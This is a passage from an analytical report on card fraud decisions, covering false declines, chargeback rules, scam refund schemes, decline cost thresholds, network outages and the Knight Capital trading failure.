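or 9 percentage points, so the true number is likely to lie between 6,100 and 7,900. To halve that margin, the issuer would have to release 400 payments and accept about 120 frauds instead of 30, which it can afford only if each one costs little. If an employee had instead picked 100 payments that looked harmless, the calculation would be worthless.

The issuer still doesn't know which of the 10,000 refused customers were genuine. It may also see no reason to lower the error rate, even when feedback can reveal it. With the earlier figures of a $64 loss and an $8 cost per false decline, refusing is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above 11%. An issuer that cared only about those costs would keep refusing a group in which 30% of payments were fraudulent, even though the other 70% came from genuine customers.

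### Releasing payments unevenly

Releasing every flagged payment at the same rate wastes money on near-certain frauds. A company learns most from payments just above its threshold, where the model is least sure. Manapat's improved version releases many of those but very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The company then has to correct for the uneven rates by counting each released payment as 1/*q* payments, where *q* was its probability of release. A payment released at a rate of 5% therefore counts as 20.

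Manapat gave an example with invented numbers. A model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets 5% of those, or 5,000, go through anyway. Of these, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment is weighted to count for 20 flagged ones, so the 4,000 represent 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds fell below the threshold, so the model identified 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, the company would count 4,000 of 14,000 and conclude that its model identified only 29%.

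Prati and Ribeiro de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured this effect on 284,807 real card payments. They simulated the missing labels by giving the evaluator the true label for every approved payment but for only a random 10% of flagged ones. Using the known labels without weights understated the share of fraud caught by about 42 percentage points and overstated the share of genuine payments left unflagged by around 20 points.

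Weighting by the release probability brought the estimate of fraud caught to within about half a point of the truth, whether or not labels were delayed. The researchers' own method fills in each missing label with the model's estimated probability of fraud, after adjusting those probabilities to match the outcomes seen so far. Its estimate of fraud caught was one point too low when labels arrived immediately and 14 points too low when they were late.

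An issuer's error would probably differ from 42 points, because the test model was too inaccurate for any bank to use. It flagged roughly a quarter of all payments, and fewer than 1% of those were fraudulent. But a better model would be biased in the same direction, because the records would still omit a larger share of the frauds it caught than of the frauds it missed. The weighting also requires exact release probabilities. The researchers knew these because they had simulated the releases, and a company that makes its own random releases can log the probabilities, as Manapat recommended.

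Even with the right weights, a few payments can dominate the result. Stripe's first estimates over a rolling 90-day window fluctuated widely because a single released payment could count as 10,000. Repeated attempts are a problem too, because a thief who tries a card ten times, with a separate 5% chance of release each time, has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The attempts are also not independent evidence, since the same person made them all. Manapat therefore advised releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together.

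Any published false decline rate depends on an estimate of how many refused payments were legitimate. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures describe the same payments, a million of them would include about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked payments. Even if Radar stopped every fraud, about half of the payments it refused would be legitimate.

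### Customers who dispute their own purchases

Disputes supply much of the evidence about wrong approvals, but some are false. Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026), which the company sponsored and Javelin Strategy & Research produced, defines "friendly fraud" as a legitimate payment that a customer later disputes, either to avoid paying or because they don't recognize it. A customer may honestly not recognize a payment because the name on the statement differs from the shop's name or because they forgot a subscription. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025) describes deliberate abuse as common and growing. Whether the dispute is an honest mistake or deliberate abuse, a bank that accepts it as fraud records a genuine purchase as fraudulent.

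Nobody knows how often this happens. In Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026), merchants attributed an average of 43.8% of their chargebacks to friendly fraud. The same report also gives estimates of 75%, based on data from Visa, and 86%, based on Chargebacks911's own data. The merchants' figure comes from a survey of more than 250 of them, according to Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026). Merchants lose money on chargebacks and Chargebacks911 sells services to manage them, so both have reasons to blame customers. The estimates also cover all chargebacks, including complaints about goods that never arrived, so the share of false reports among disputes that allege fraud could be quite different.

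A successful dispute is weak evidence that a thief made the payment, because issuers don't have a strong incentive to check. The Mastercard report found that almost 90% of disputes end in the customer's favor. In its survey of 100 chargeback executives at US card issuers, 67% of issuers saw customers use their cards more after winning a fraud dispute. One in five institutions did not track how many payments each customer disputed, most often because they did not want to inconvenience customers.

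False disputes can also distort the results of random release. In the example with 100 released payments, if 44% of the 30 reported frauds were really the cardholder's own purchases, only about 17 of the 100 would be fraudulent. The estimate of genuine customers among the 10,000 refusals would rise from 7,000 to about 8,300. A model trained on the same labels would also learn to rate ordinary purchases as more likely to be fraudulent.

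### Fraudsters learn faster than issuers

A thief gets faster and more reliable feedback than the bank does, because the thief learns within seconds of every attempt whether the payment went through. Criminals exploit this through card testing, in which they try many stolen card numbers in quick succession to find out which ones still work. Stripe reports that fraud on its network has shifted from mainly ordinary stolen-card fraud toward a mix that includes more high-speed card testing.

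Mao and colleagues describe fraudsters who constantly test a company's defenses and place many more orders as soon as they find a gap. Genuine customers change their habits too, for instance when a company launches a new product, but fraudsters tend to adapt faster. Microsoft's team responded by feeding recent fraud rates into the model as inputs. They calculated each rate over a short and a long period:

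fraud rate = fraudulent payments in the period / all payments in the period.

If the rate rises, the scores of new payments can rise with it before anyone retrains the model. But many chargebacks for the latest payments have not yet arrived, so the newest rates are too low. For one of Microsoft's business partners, the incomplete rates followed the same trend as the final ones, which made them useful despite the delay.

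Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated a sudden change by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. The model trained on delayed labels lost 12.5% of its card precision, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent. The averaged models, which also used investigators' recent answers, lost 7.7%.

Retraining on old labels helped little with more gradual changes. In the 2014–2015 data, a model that nobody updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, while a model retrained every day on labels delayed by 15 days found 24. The gap was larger in the 2013 data, 20 against 24, but the averaged models found 38 in both periods. Most of the benefit came from the few cases where an investigator had recently called the cardholder.

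### The condition restated

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the original condition that the issuer soon and reliably learns whether a decision was right. Within about ten days, an issuer can discover most of the wrong approvals that will ever come to light, although an unknown share of the fraud reports are false. It learns about false declines only from customers who respond or complain, unless it deliberately lets some suspected fraud through. From this it can estimate its error rates within weeks or months and improve its model, but it often cannot tell whether a particular decline was a mistake.

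## Reversibility: what can be undone after a wrong decision

By the time an issuer learns that it approved a fraudulent purchase, often days later, the thief may already have the headphones. The bank can refund the cardholder the $64, but the refund doesn't undo the purchase. People call card payments reversible in three senses, and each kind of mistake is reversible in only some of them.

Undoing a decision puts everyone back where they would have been without it. If a shop has not yet shipped an order, it can cancel the order and return the money, and nobody loses more than a little time. Compensation leaves the event as it is and pays the person it harmed, so someone else carries the loss. Trying again means that a person whose payment failed can soon get the same thing another way, for instance with a second card.

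| Mistake | Undo it | Compensate for it | Try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | Only until the goods leave the shop | Yes, under detailed rules | Does not apply |
| False decline | No money moved, so there is no payment to undo | The dispute rules do not cover it | Often, with another card or after an identity check |
| Frozen account | The bank can lift the freeze, but bills may have gone unpaid | Possible for late fees, hard for other harm | Only with money held elsewhere |

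### How a cardholder disputes a charge

American law treats credit and debit cards differently. With a credit card, the cardholder has not yet paid when the charge appears on the statement. Congress set the rules for disputing such a charge in the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974. Under the current version, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to get a written notice to the issuer. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days.

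Until then, the cardholder does not have to pay the disputed amount or any interest on it. The issuer is not allowed to try to collect it or report the cardholder as delinquent for withholding it. A cardholder who notices the charge for the headphones on a statement may therefore never pay the $64.

The issuer has to investigate before it rejects a claim. It can compare the purchase with the cardholder's habits or check where the goods went. It can ask for a police report, but it can't automatically reject the claim if the cardholder didn't file one. It can skip the investigation and grant the credit. Once the deadline has passed, the issuer can't take the credit back, even if it then finds proof that the cardholder made the purchase.

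When a customer disputes a debit card payment, the money has already left the account. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) describes the rules under a 1978 law. The customer can report the payment by telephone, and the bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for a point-of-sale purchase, if it first returns the money as a provisional credit that the customer can spend. In some cases it may hold back up to $50. If the bank can't prove that the customer authorized the payment, it must refund the money, subject to separate limits on liability.

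If the bank concludes that the payment was genuine, it takes back the provisional credit. For the next five business days, it must still honor checks and preauthorized transfers that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

Waiting ten business days, or two weeks, for a provisional credit is a nuisance when the sum is $64, but a thief who empties an account just before the rent is due causes trouble that a later credit won't repair. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that examiners have found some banks giving the credit after the ten-day deadline or not at all.

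### The chargeback and the merchant's answer

The cardholder claims against the issuer, which uses the chargeback to pass the cost to the merchant's side. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a 120-day limit for issuers to open a fraud dispute. Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes* lists the same limit for Mastercard's most common fraud code, counted from the transaction date.

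If a thief buys the headphones at the start of a monthly billing cycle, the statement arrives about 30 days later, and the cardholder then has 60 days to object. If the issuer receives the objection on the last day, it has only about a month left to open the chargeback.

Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes what happens next:

1. The issuer returns the payment to the acquirer with a reason, and Mastercard moves the $64 from the acquirer to the issuer.
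2. The acquirer either accepts the loss or sends the payment back with the merchant's evidence. If it sends the payment back, Mastercard returns the $64 to the acquirer.
3. The issuer can give up or object again, in a stage called pre-arbitration. If the acquirer does not respond within 30 days, it loses and the money moves a third time.
4. If the acquirer does respond and still refuses, the issuer can ask Mastercard to rule. The losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

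Visa shortens this process for fraud by assigning liability automatically when the issuer opens the dispute, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*. The merchant's side has 30 days to contest the result. In either network, the case between the banks can continue past the 90 days after which a credit card customer's refund becomes final. An issuer that loses after then generally has to absorb the cost.

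A merchant's best defense is to have checked the customer's identity beforehand. In a 2024 guide for merchants, Visa promises protection from certain fraud disputes if the customer passed Visa Secure, its identity check for online purchases. Without that check, the merchant can try to show that the cardholder made the purchase. Useful evidence includes a login from an internet address the customer had used before and delivery to the same place as an earlier, undisputed order. This helps against customers who deny their own purchases, but the merchant usually has no such evidence when the buyer was a thief.

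Contesting a chargeback is also expensive. In the survey that Mastercard sponsored, 200 large American online and subscription merchants reported spending an average of $46 on outside fees and $82 on internal work for each chargeback they handled. At those averages, a shop would spend $128 to defend the sale, twice the price of the headphones, and would lose money even if it won.

The cost of responding to disputes may fall as software takes over this work too. Visa is testing a tool that uses generative AI to write merchants' responses and predicts their chance of winning, and it plans to expand the pilot in late 2026. If responses become cheap, merchants will have reason to contest many small disputes that they now accept.

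### Where the loss ends up

Suppose the shop paid $40 for the headphones. After the theft and before any dispute, the cardholder is down $64 and the shop is up $24, so together they have lost $40. A successful chargeback returns the cardholder's $64 and leaves the shop, also an honest party, with the whole $40 loss. It also adds to the total loss, because the shop spends up to $128 on handling the case.

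This is compensation, and it works well for the cardholder. Visa warns merchants in its guide that they can lose both the payment and the merchandise. It also requires the acquirer to pay if the merchant's account is empty, so the refund does not depend on the merchant staying in business. Cardholders charged back $34 billion in debit and credit card payments in 2025, according to the Mastercard-sponsored report, although that total includes complaints about undelivered or faulty goods as well as fraud.

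A wrong approval can be undone only before the buyer gets the goods. The online merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied used this time to hold doubtful orders for its analysts to review. A shop that sells downloads or gift codes has almost no time to do this unless it makes genuine customers wait, and a restaurant has none.

### How many genuine payments fail

The American dispute rules apply to errors such as unauthorized charges, wrong amounts and, for credit cards, goods that never arrived. Neither the credit card list of errors nor the debit card list includes a payment that the bank wrongly refused, so the customer's remedy is to try again.

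That is often enough, as it was for about half of the cardholders in the survey Visa cited, but it requires a second card and a purchase that can wait. Trying the same card again may fail for the same reason, since the model receives almost the same information, and repeated attempts can look like a thief testing a stolen number.

The best-known estimate of false declines is old. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) estimated that 15% of American cardholders had experienced at least one in the past year, and that the refused payments were worth almost $118 billion a year. Of those cardholders, 39% said they had abandoned the card. Javelin surveyed 3,200 adults and calculated the $118 billion separately. Javelin named no sponsor, but it sells research and consulting to banks and payment companies, and it presented the findings as a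 reason for issuers to invest in better authorization systems.

The 15% is plausible. If every card payment independently carried the 0.1% risk of a false decline that Stripe reports, someone who made 150 payments a year would have a

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 14%

chance of at least one false decline. A rate that sounds negligible per payment can therefore affect one customer in seven over a year.

The $118 billion is much harder to believe. Even if all of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States had held a card, 15% of them would be 37.5 million people, with an average of more than $3,000 each in wrongly refused payments in one year. At Stripe's rate, $118 billion in refusals would imply $118 trillion in attempted spending, more than six times the American economy of 2015. Stripe's rate comes from a different company and a later period, and issuers may refuse large payments far more often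 than small ones. These differences could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not most of it.

Even a correct total of refused amounts would overstate the harm, because it counts the full value of a payment that the customer made a minute later with another card. It would also understate the worst cases, since someone who misses the last flight home because of a $200 refusal has lost more than the $200 that a survey would record.

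Cardholders are not a reliable source either, because they often don't know whether the bank refused a payment because it suspected fraud, found too little money in the account or received a mistyped number. Only issuers could produce a sound current figure, by letting through random samples of suspicious payments as Manapat recommended, and they have little reason to publish the result. It remains unknown how many refused customers could not buy what they needed at all.

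### Frozen accounts

A bank that suspects fraud may refuse the payment and also block the card or the whole account, sometimes for many days, as Mellon Bank did under its old rules.

Most false declines are bearable because the customer can try again, but customers can't do that if all their money is in a frozen account. This happened during the pandemic to Bank of America customers who received unemployment benefits on its prepaid cards. Freezing a debit or prepaid account cuts people off from money they already own, whereas freezing a credit card only stops them from borrowing.

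A bank can quickly lift a freeze once it realizes the mistake, and it can refund a late fee, but it can't easily work out how much to compensate a customer for an eviction notice or a week without groceries. The harm grows with every day the freeze lasts, so fast review matters much more for a freeze than for a single refused payment.

Under American billing rules, a credit card issuer may not restrict or close an account solely because the customer disputed a charge in good faith, but the rules do not stop it from freezing an account because a payment looked suspicious.

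### Why victims of bank transfer fraud recover less

A card purchase is a pull payment, in which the merchant asks the cardholder's bank for the money. In a push payment, such as a bank transfer, the payer sends the money directly to another account, and the money is usually hard to recall. This difference affects who bears fraud losses. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024.

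Customers bore 38% of card fraud losses, according to both Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025) and Huertas and Schmidt's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets and AI-linked fraud trends*. They lost roughly €0.5 billion of the €1.3 billion in total card losses, and roughly €1.9 billion of the €2.2 billion in total transfer losses.

Irreversibility may not explain all of this gap of 47 percentage points, because the two kinds of fraud also differ in who orders the payment. In most card fraud, a criminal uses stolen details, whereas in most transfer fraud the criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money. Banks are much less willing to refund a payment that the customer approved.

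A rough calculation shows how much of the gap deception could explain. Let *m* be the share of transfer losses that come from deceiving the payer, *s* the part of those losses that users bear, and *r* the part that users bear of all other transfer losses. Then

0.85 = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

Suppose deceived customers get nothing back, so *s* is 1. Huertas and Schmidt put deception at 74% of fraudulent transfers by value, up from 65% in 2023. If losses divide the same way, *r* is about 42%, close to the 38% for cards, and deception explains nearly the whole gap. But Payment Expert reports only that deception made up more than half. If the share was 55%, *r* is 67%, and deception explains less than half of the gap. If banks refund some deceived customers, *r* is higher still. The published shares therefore don't show whether deception explains most of the gap.

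Huertas and Schmidt report that users' share of card losses ranged from 12% in one European country to more than 87% in another. Card payments are about equally reversible across Europe, so something else must cause most of that spread. Huertas and Schmidt suggest that countries interpret "authorization" and "gross negligence" differently. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) also points to national rules on liability and redress.

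Still, a deceived cardholder can have a remedy that a deceived bank transfer customer lacks. If a fake online shop takes $64 for headphones and sends nothing, a customer who paid by card can dispute the payment because the goods never arrived, even though they authorized it. If the shop has emptied its account, the card network's rules make its acquirer, a solvent company, pay whether or not anyone can recover the money from the criminal. With a bank transfer, no acquirer has agreed to pay if the recipient doesn't.

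Cyprus Mail reports that average losses per case tend to be higher on instant transfers, which the European report links to their speed and irrevocability. By the time the victim calls the bank, the money may have passed through several other accounts.

### Refunds for scam victims in the UK

Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a transfer. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim for payments within the UK over Faster Payments, the country's system for near-instant transfers, but it does not make those transfers easier to recall.

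Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the regulator had planned a £415,000 refund limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. Firms can deduct a fee of £50 or £100 unless the victim is vulnerable, and they can refuse to refund customers who were particularly careless or took part in the fraud. The scheme does not cover international transfers or cryptocurrency.

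Before the rule, refunds depended heavily on the victim's bank. Firms reimbursed 60% of losses by value between January and early October 2024, but reimbursement rates at the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups differed by 61 percentage points, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims with eligible claims got back 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the rule's first 18 months. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, which is less time than American banks are allowed for deciding a disputed debit card payment.

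The 88% leaves out many victims because it covers only the 301,500 claims that qualified, out of about 438,300 made in that period. A review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, summarized in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, found that reimbursement across all claims rose from 54% to 65%. Frontier put the rate for eligible claims alone at 97%. The regulator's 88% is lower partly because it counts money above the limit and below the fee as unreimbursed. The 65% is the most useful of these figures for someone who has just lost money and does not yet know whether their claim qualifies.

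Critics expected a guaranteed refund to make people careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, because a lenient firm would refund careless customers without recording their carelessness. Frontier's estimate that the policy reduced the number of scams by nearly 35,000 is more persuasive, since widespread carelessness should have increased it.

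Frontier also estimated that the policy cut losses by £73 million a year and brought a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million after firms' extra costs. This counts against the objection that Silvija Krupena of the financial crime company RedCompass Labs had made to Payment Expert (2026) in February, that the scheme was "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The firms with the most fraud before the rule improved the most, as one would expect if having to pay refunds gave them a reason to stop scams.

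Some of the fall could still be displacement, since criminals have an incentive to steer victims toward payments that firms are less careful to stop, such as those outside the scheme. A bank that has to pay for every scam also has a stronger reason to delay or refuse transfers that look doubtful, even if some are genuine. The regulator's published results cover scams and refunds, but not the genuine transfers that banks held up.

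## Limited stakes: how much one decision can cost

Refunds and second cards repair many mistakes but not all, so the size of the mistake matters too. Most card payments are small. According to the Federal Reserve, the average American debit purchase in 2023 was $36.99 in person and $63.96 for remote payments, which is almost exactly the price of the headphones. Fraud losses are also small on average. The average loss per fraudulent payment was $128.42 on the networks that traditionally use PINs, and a little more than half that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard.

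A single payment can be larger than average, but it can't exceed the unused credit on a credit card, or the account balance plus any overdraft the bank allows on a debit card. Many issuers also cap spending per day. These limits work even when the fraud score is wrong, because the software checks them separately.

The daily cap matters because thieves rarely stop at one payment. If the cap is *D* and the issuer blocks the card after *t* days, the thief can take at most *D* × *t* or the available credit, whichever is smaller. With a $1,000 cap and $5,000 of credit, a thief can take up to $3,000 if the card stays open for three days and up to $5,000 if it stays open for ten.

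All these limits apply to wrong approvals. No account setting limits the harm from a false decline, which depends on what the customer needed to buy.

### When refusing is the cheaper mistake

Declining a payment does less expected harm than approving it when the probability of fraud is above *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *L* is the loss from wrongly approving a payment and *C* is the harm from wrongly declining one.

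If *L* is $64 and *C* is $6, the threshold is 6/70, or about 8.6%. A payment with a 10% chance of fraud costs $6.40 on average to approve (10% of $64) and $5.40 to refuse (90% of $6), so the issuer refuses it, even though nine out of ten such payments are genuine.

If the customer needs food or medicine and has no other way to pay, and going without does $600 worth of harm, the threshold rises to 600/664, so the payment should go through unless the chance of fraud is above about 90%. At the same 10% chance of fraud, refusing now costs $540 on average and approving still costs $6.40.

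The rule works only if the score is a true probability, as Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*. If only 5% of the payments that a model scores at 10% are fraudulent, an issuer with a *C* of $6 will refuse customers it should have approved. An issuer can check whether its scores are accurate by releasing some suspect payments at random.

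### Whose costs count

The $6 is a guess, and an issuer could defend very different numbers. When an issuer refuses a debit payment, it immediately loses the interchange fee that the merchant's bank would have paid it. For payments subject to the federal fee cap, that fee averaged 22 cents in 2023 on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The rest of the $6 represents business that an annoyed customer might take elsewhere. If *C* includes only the 22-cent fee, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

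The issuer's *L* can also be less than $64, since issuers bore only 28% of debit fraud losses in 2023. An issuer that expected to bear 28% of this loss, about $18, would set its threshold at 25% if *C* were $6. A self-interested issuer could therefore justify a threshold of 0.3% or 25% for the same purchase, depending on which costs it counts.

Published fraud models mostly count the company's administrative costs. In both *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) and the work of Höppner and colleagues, a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, *A*, and every alert costs a fixed sum, *c*, to investigate. The company pays *c* even when the alert is right, so the threshold for flagging a payment is a fraud probability of *c* / *A*. Höppner and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud and an alert cost of €10. Approving the payment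 would lose €100 on average, which is more than the cost of an alert, so the system treats it as fraud.

The customer's harm does not appear in that calculation, although Höppner and colleagues say that a company could add a cost for the trouble a cardholder experiences. If each false alarm also does harm *h* to the customer, their general formula gives a threshold of

(*c* + *h*) / (*A* + *h*).

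With *h* at €600, the threshold for the €1,000 payment rises from 1% to 38%, and the payment goes through.

*Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) cites an estimate that each dollar of fraud costs a company $2.40 in total, and notes that this excludes the cost to the victim. It measures the cost of a false alarm as the time needed to correct it. Applying the $2.40 to the headphones raises *L* to $153.60, which lowers the threshold from 8.6% to 3.8% when *C* is $6. A company that counts the indirect costs of fraud but not those of refusals will therefore turn away more genuine customers.

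*L* should sometimes include future fraud as well. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that models that weigh only a payment's value can miss the early frauds on a stolen card. Suppose a thief tests a card with a $2 purchase. With a *C* of $6, the issuer would approve it at any fraud probability up to 75%. If approving a fraudulent test led to another $300 in losses, the threshold should be about 2%.

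The customer's *C* is harder to estimate, because the issuer can't tell from the payment request whether the customer has another card. Suppose one refused customer in 100 suffers $600 of harm and the other 99 suffer $6 each. The average is $11.94, which gives a threshold of about 16%. If the customer who would suffer $600 of harm makes a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent, the issuer will refuse it, at an average cost of $480, when approving it would have cost an average of $12.80. An issuer can reduce this problem by asking for proof of identity instead of refusing. It could also set a higher *C* for pharmacies, but that would give thieves a reason to use stolen cards there.

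### A million small payments

Small stakes per decision keep the total small only if the errors are largely independent. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, about 0.12% of American debit payments in 2023 were fraudulent. Suppose an issuer approves a million payments of $64, each with an independent 0.12% chance of being a total loss. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.0012 × $64 = $76,800,

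and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from that figure, is

$64 × √(1,000,000 × 0.0012 × 0.9988) ≈ $2,200.

In about 19 cases out of 20, the total will be between $72,000 and $81,000. The issuer can treat a sum that predictable as an ordinary business expense.

Now suppose the payments share a single fault that has a 0.12% chance of occurring. If it occurs, all million payments become losses. Each payment is as risky as before, and the expected loss is still $76,800. But the issuer will lose either nothing or $64 million, and the standard deviation is about $2.2 million, a thousand times larger than before.

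Mistakes that happen together because they share a cause are correlated errors, and even a weak connection matters when there are many decisions. If every pair of payments has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + 999,999 × *r*).

A correlation of 0.0001 between payments is far too small to notice in any two of them, but it makes the standard deviation ten times larger. Real card fraud is correlated to some degree, since one data breach can expose many cards and one gang can exploit the same gap at many shops. Even careful inspection of individual payments would not reveal the size of this risk.

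The $64 million is an extreme case, because most payments would still be genuine if an issuer's fraud check failed and approved everything. But a fault that refused everything would harm nearly every customer it reached. At $6 each, refusing a million genuine payments costs $6 million, almost 80 times the expected fraud loss.

### When a network refuses everyone

Mastercard payments failed across Australia on Saturday, August 15, 2026. Mastercard blamed a scheduled system update, according to *A scheduled update declined Mastercards across Australia* (Dina, 2026). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the outage lasted from 2:25 p.m. to about 4 p.m. and listed problems at four banks, including Commonwealth Bank. Commonwealth Bank called it a global Mastercard issue, according to The Straits Times (*Mastercard payments being declined in Australia,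 bank says*, 2026).

A customer can often get around one false decline by using another card. During the Mastercard outage in Australia, some shoppers' backup cards failed too, according to TechSpot's *A botched Mastercard update left Australian shoppers unable to pay* (2026). They left their carts and went home for cash, and the cards were working again by the time they returned. The harm from one refusal therefore depends on how many others happen at the same time, and an estimate of *C* from ordinary days will be too low for an outage. Outages also hurt merchants. Before the fix, a bar manager in Melbourne told reporters that the failure could affect 40% of the night's takings.

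Visa's European outage of June 1, 2018, lasted longer, and Visa described it in a letter to a committee of the British Parliament. Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals 'rare' datacentre switch fault as root cause* summarizes the letter. Visa had two data centers. Each could handle all of its European payments and had a backup for its main network switch. But a component in one switch failed only partially, which kept the backup from taking over and delayed the move to the other data center.

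During the outage, 5.2 million of 51.2 million attempted payments failed. At the false decline rate of 0.1% that Stripe reports, about 51,000 would have failed, so the outage produced roughly 100 times as many refusals. Probably fewer than 5.2 million people were affected, since some customers must have tried more than once. About 35% of payments failed during two peaks, which lasted 10 and 50 minutes, compared with 7% during the rest of the incident.

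Fraud screening can fail in the same way, though neither outage began with a judgment about fraud. In August 2025, PayPal's security filter failed completely or almost completely, according to a German newspaper report cited by The Paypers (2025). German banks saw millions of suspicious direct debits from PayPal and blocked them. The newspaper put the total at more than €10 billion, while a banking source told Reuters it was between hundreds of millions and billions. Without PayPal's filter to separate good debits from bad ones, the banks held up both, and merchants had to wait for their money, as TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* describes.

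### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital is a clearer example of small automated decisions adding up to a ruinous total. The broker handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong on August 1, 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

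Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a trading program that was about to start at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace the old Power Peg function, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the new program reached that server on August 1, they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

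In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares sold without owning them). It lost more than $460 million, or about $115 per trade, which is less than the average loss from a fraudulent payment on the PIN networks.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. Staff had to watch the screen of its main monitoring tool, which did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from.

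Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse.

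A card issuer is less exposed to this kind of runaway loss because it only approves or declines requests that other people make, while Knight's router generated its own orders. If an issuer's fraud check failed, its losses would grow only as fast as thieves found the gap, though they can find it quickly through card testing.

### Limits, staged releases and automatic stops

A simple formula helps to compare the safeguards against such a loss:

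total loss = bad decisions per minute × average loss per bad decision × minutes until they stop.

Knight lost roughly $460 million by making about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of $115 per trade. The average loss was already small, so the company could have saved far more by trading more slowly or stopping sooner than by reducing the loss on each trade.

A rate limit reduces the number of actions a system can take before someone stops it. If Knight's router had been limited to 1,000 trades a minute, the same 45 minutes at the same average loss would have cost about $5 million. A cap on payments per hour limits losses on a card in the same way. It is hard to set a limit low enough to slow down a fault or a thief but high enough for a busy trading day or a holiday shopper.

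A limit on the total works even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. If Knight's position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. But the account also held positions from other sources, so a hard stop at $2 million might sometimes have blocked legitimate trading.

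An SEC rule in force since July 2011 already required brokers to have such limits. Their controls had to block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds for the whole firm, and catch duplicate orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that they met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

In a staged release, a company tries a change on a small part of its traffic before using it everywhere. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time, over several days. But the trading program did not start until August 1, so Knight could not see from the earlier stages how the servers would handle its orders. A staged release helps only if real cases pass through each stage and someone compares the results before going further.

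For card payments, this works much better against false declines than against wrong approvals. Suppose the European retail bank described earlier sends 1% of its daily payments, or 42,000, through a new model. At its usual rate, it would expect about 39 fraud flags a day from them. A faulty model that flagged 1% of these payments would produce about 420, and the bank would notice within hours. If the new model let too much fraud through instead, the bank might not find out for ten days or more, because many frauds take that long to surface.

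An automatic stop ends bad decisions sooner. Visa's staff learned of the faulty switch at 2:35 p.m. and took until about 7:10 p.m. to shut down the system that was causing the failures. Visa admitted that it had no software to detect such a failure automatically (Tech Monitor, 2018), and told Parliament that it was working on a more automated way to isolate faulty components.

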